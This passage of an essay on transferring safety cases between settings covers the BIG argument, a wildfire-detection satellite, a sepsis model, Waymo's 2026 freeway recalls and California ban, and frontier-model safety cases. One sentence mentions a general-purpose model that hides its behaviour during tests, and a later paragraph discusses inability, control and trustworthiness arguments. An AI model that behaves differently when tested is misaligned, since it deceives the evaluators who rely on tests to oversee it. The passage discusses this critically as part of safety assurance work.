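Habli and colleagues combine these ideas in the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It arranges in layers the modules proposed by McDermid and colleagues. The ethical argument, about who benefits and who bears the risk, rests on the argument about the whole system, which rests on arguments about the models inside it.

One example is a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires. The engineers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire or send crews to one that does not exist. From these they derived measurable requirements. The service must detect 95 percent of the active fires that the satellite photographs, locate each within 200 metres and send an alert within three hours of its start. It must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

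If another country wanted the system, both hazards and the kinds of requirement would still apply, but the numbers might not. Three hours could be too long where dry grass burns quickly, and 52 false alarms could overwhelm a region with two fire crews. The test results would also need checking, because smoke over a tropical forest may look different from smoke over scrubland.

In another example, researchers used a hazard to guide a model's training. The model recommended treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in dose can be dangerous. It recommended a large change in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised these changes in training, the figure fell to 8 percent. Developers of other medical models could use the same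 procedure, but they would have to define a dangerous change separately for each drug. The system argument is still necessary, since 8 percent is more than twice the clinicians' rate and a hospital would have to decide how to handle those cases.

Habli and colleagues accept that some findings about general-purpose models matter in every setting. For example, a model that hides its behaviour during tests is a concern in a bank or a hospital. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not do this, but to leave open whether it is safe until someone knows where it will be used.

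The BIG argument needs more case studies, as its developers say. They also acknowledge the criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate. Industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible.

### Robotaxis on new streets and on freeways

Self-driving taxis are a good practical test of whether a safety case transfers because the same software moves from city to city in public view. Waymo, whose recent expansion is the best documented, starts with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Engineers can stage situations on a closed course that are rare on the road, and they learn from local driving how often each situation occurs in the new city.

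Waymo expanded rapidly in 2026. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that the company would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that three of those cities were open to the public by September, bringing the total to 14. The total reached 15 by November.

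Removing a supervisor changes how a vehicle is used, even if it drives on the same streets. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that advises developers of automated vehicles, notes that the industry has a standard way to describe where a vehicle can drive but not how people will operate it. It recommends a separate document covering, for example, how trips begin and what remote staff do. Without one, a company may overlook a change that should make it revise its safety case.

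Much of the safety evidence seems to have carried over. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The figure is the company's own, and because it is an average, it could be correct even if the cars handled some rare situation badly.

Closed freeway lanes were one such situation. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) mentions several incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo later resumed freeway rides. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and the cars did not hit anything.

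California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" to the public. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to stay off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed with a software update before filing the recall.

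These incidents happened in some of Waymo's longest-established markets, so experience in a city did not guarantee safety on all its roads. The same failures could not have appeared in markets where Waymo did not offer freeway rides. The type of road and the state of the lanes mattered more than the city. A safety case that defined its operating domain mainly by a list of cities would have missed these factors.

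The transfer bound helps explain how a good overall record can coexist with such failures. Suppose cars meet a closed lane on one in 2,000 city-street trips and one in 100 freeway trips. Then $w$ is 20, and 3,000 city-street trips would include only one or two closed lanes. To be 95 percent confident that the cars mishandle fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes and no failures, however many miles the cars had driven elsewhere. They could stage many of these encounters on a closed course, but the incidents after the June recall suggest that their tests did not represent the closures the cars later met.

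Waymo's decision to take its cars off freeways in every city also shows that evidence of failure transfers more easily than evidence of success. All the cars had the same weakness, so a failure in San Francisco was a good reason to worry about freeways in Phoenix. A thousand successful trips in San Francisco would have given much less reason for confidence in Phoenix, because they might not have included the situations that cause trouble there.

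The withdrawal followed much the same logic as transfer assurance, since Waymo restricted the operating domain while it worked on the software. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) recommends planning for this by attaching indicators to the claims in a safety case. Some, such as the rate of sensor faults, give early warning, while others, such as crashes and traffic violations, measure harm or near misses directly. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the company may have to ground the fleet. Driving into a closed lane is an obvious indicator for a robotaxi, but companies that sell chatbots have fewer indicators this clear.

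### General-purpose models inside other products

Some companies now build general-purpose models into products that can injure people. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) mentions assistants that talk to patients and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. Many of these products rely on closed models that the product makers cannot inspect. In theory the model is a safety element out of context, but its developer cannot give a short list of assumptions, as a motor's maker can, because it wants people to use the model for almost anything.

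The product's maker can reuse the developer's evidence about dangerous capabilities but still has to test the finished product, and a change to the model may invalidate those tests. Suppose a clinic's assistant runs on a model that the developer updates every month, and the maker wants evidence that each version fails in no more than 0.1 percent of conversations. That takes 3,000 test conversations without a failure each month, or 36,000 a year. If a doctor needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes 3,000 hours a year, which is too much for one doctor.

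The maker could reduce this by keeping one version for longer, if the developer allows it, or by having software check the simpler answers. It could also rerun only the tests that an update might affect, as Picardi and colleagues suggest. But they had in mind updates that leave large parts of a model unchanged, and a clinic that rents a closed model may not know which parts have changed.

### Criticism of safety cases for frontier models

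The developers of the most advanced models have begun to write their own safety cases. Feakins and colleagues (2026) argue that research on these documents has adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method.

Their main complaint is about timing. A traditional safety case begins when engineers start designing a system and continues until they retire it. Research on frontier models has mostly covered the decision to deploy, and the usual argument is that testers found no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data. (OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation before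 a training run continues would meet part of this complaint.)

They also want a closer link to hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, assess each risk and decide how much risk is acceptable. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument explains why those results are sufficient. Without that explanation, anyone who wants to use the model elsewhere cannot tell which assumptions the conclusion depends on or check whether those assumptions still hold.

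One defence is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, so no hazard list written beforehand can be complete. This is a reason to update the list as new abilities appear, as a safety case maintained throughout a system's life is supposed to do. A stronger defence is that departing from the full method is not necessarily a mistake, since there is a lack of evidence that traditional safety cases prevent accidents. But the missing steps serve a purpose even without such evidence, because developers are unlikely to test for a hazard that nobody has listed.

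How well a frontier safety case transfers depends on the type of argument. Habli and colleagues describe arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that its behaviour is trustworthy. Inability arguments transfer best, although a new tool or further training can give a model an ability it lacked. Control arguments transfer only if the new setting has the same controls. A developer may be able to halt its own research model within seconds, but that doesn't protect a hospital running a copy on its own computers. Trustworthiness is hardest to judge, because a model may behave well only in situations that resemble its tests.

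### From the hospital to the police station

The police could reuse much of the hospital's work, including its procedure for measuring errors and the structure of its argument. They could also start from its list of hazards, such as a missing "not", but would have to add hazards that hospitals do not face, such as attributing a suspect's words to the officer. The hospital's test results would still be useful evidence about one component, the recognition of clear adult speech. Any failures the hospital had found would be at least as useful, because the police would know what to test first.

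To reuse a safety case made for doctors' transcription software, the police would have to write a new claim and choose a new pass mark, since the same error causes different harm in court than in a clinic. They would also need new results for the whole system, including the officers who check the transcripts. Before relying on officers to catch mistakes, the police could insert known errors into 200 transcripts and count how many the officers find. If officers caught 90 percent, the argument that worked for doctors would probably still hold. If they caught only 30 percent, the police would need a second reader or much more accurate software.

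The force could start with a smaller operating domain. If interviews with children and interpreters made up four of the five percentage points of untested recordings, leaving those interviews to human transcribers would cut the bound from 7 percent to about 3 percent before any new tests. That is still too high for evidence in a criminal trial, but 3,000 error-free adult interviews would lower the bound to 0.1 percent. Children's interviews would need their own tests, since the adult results would be weak evidence of accuracy on them.
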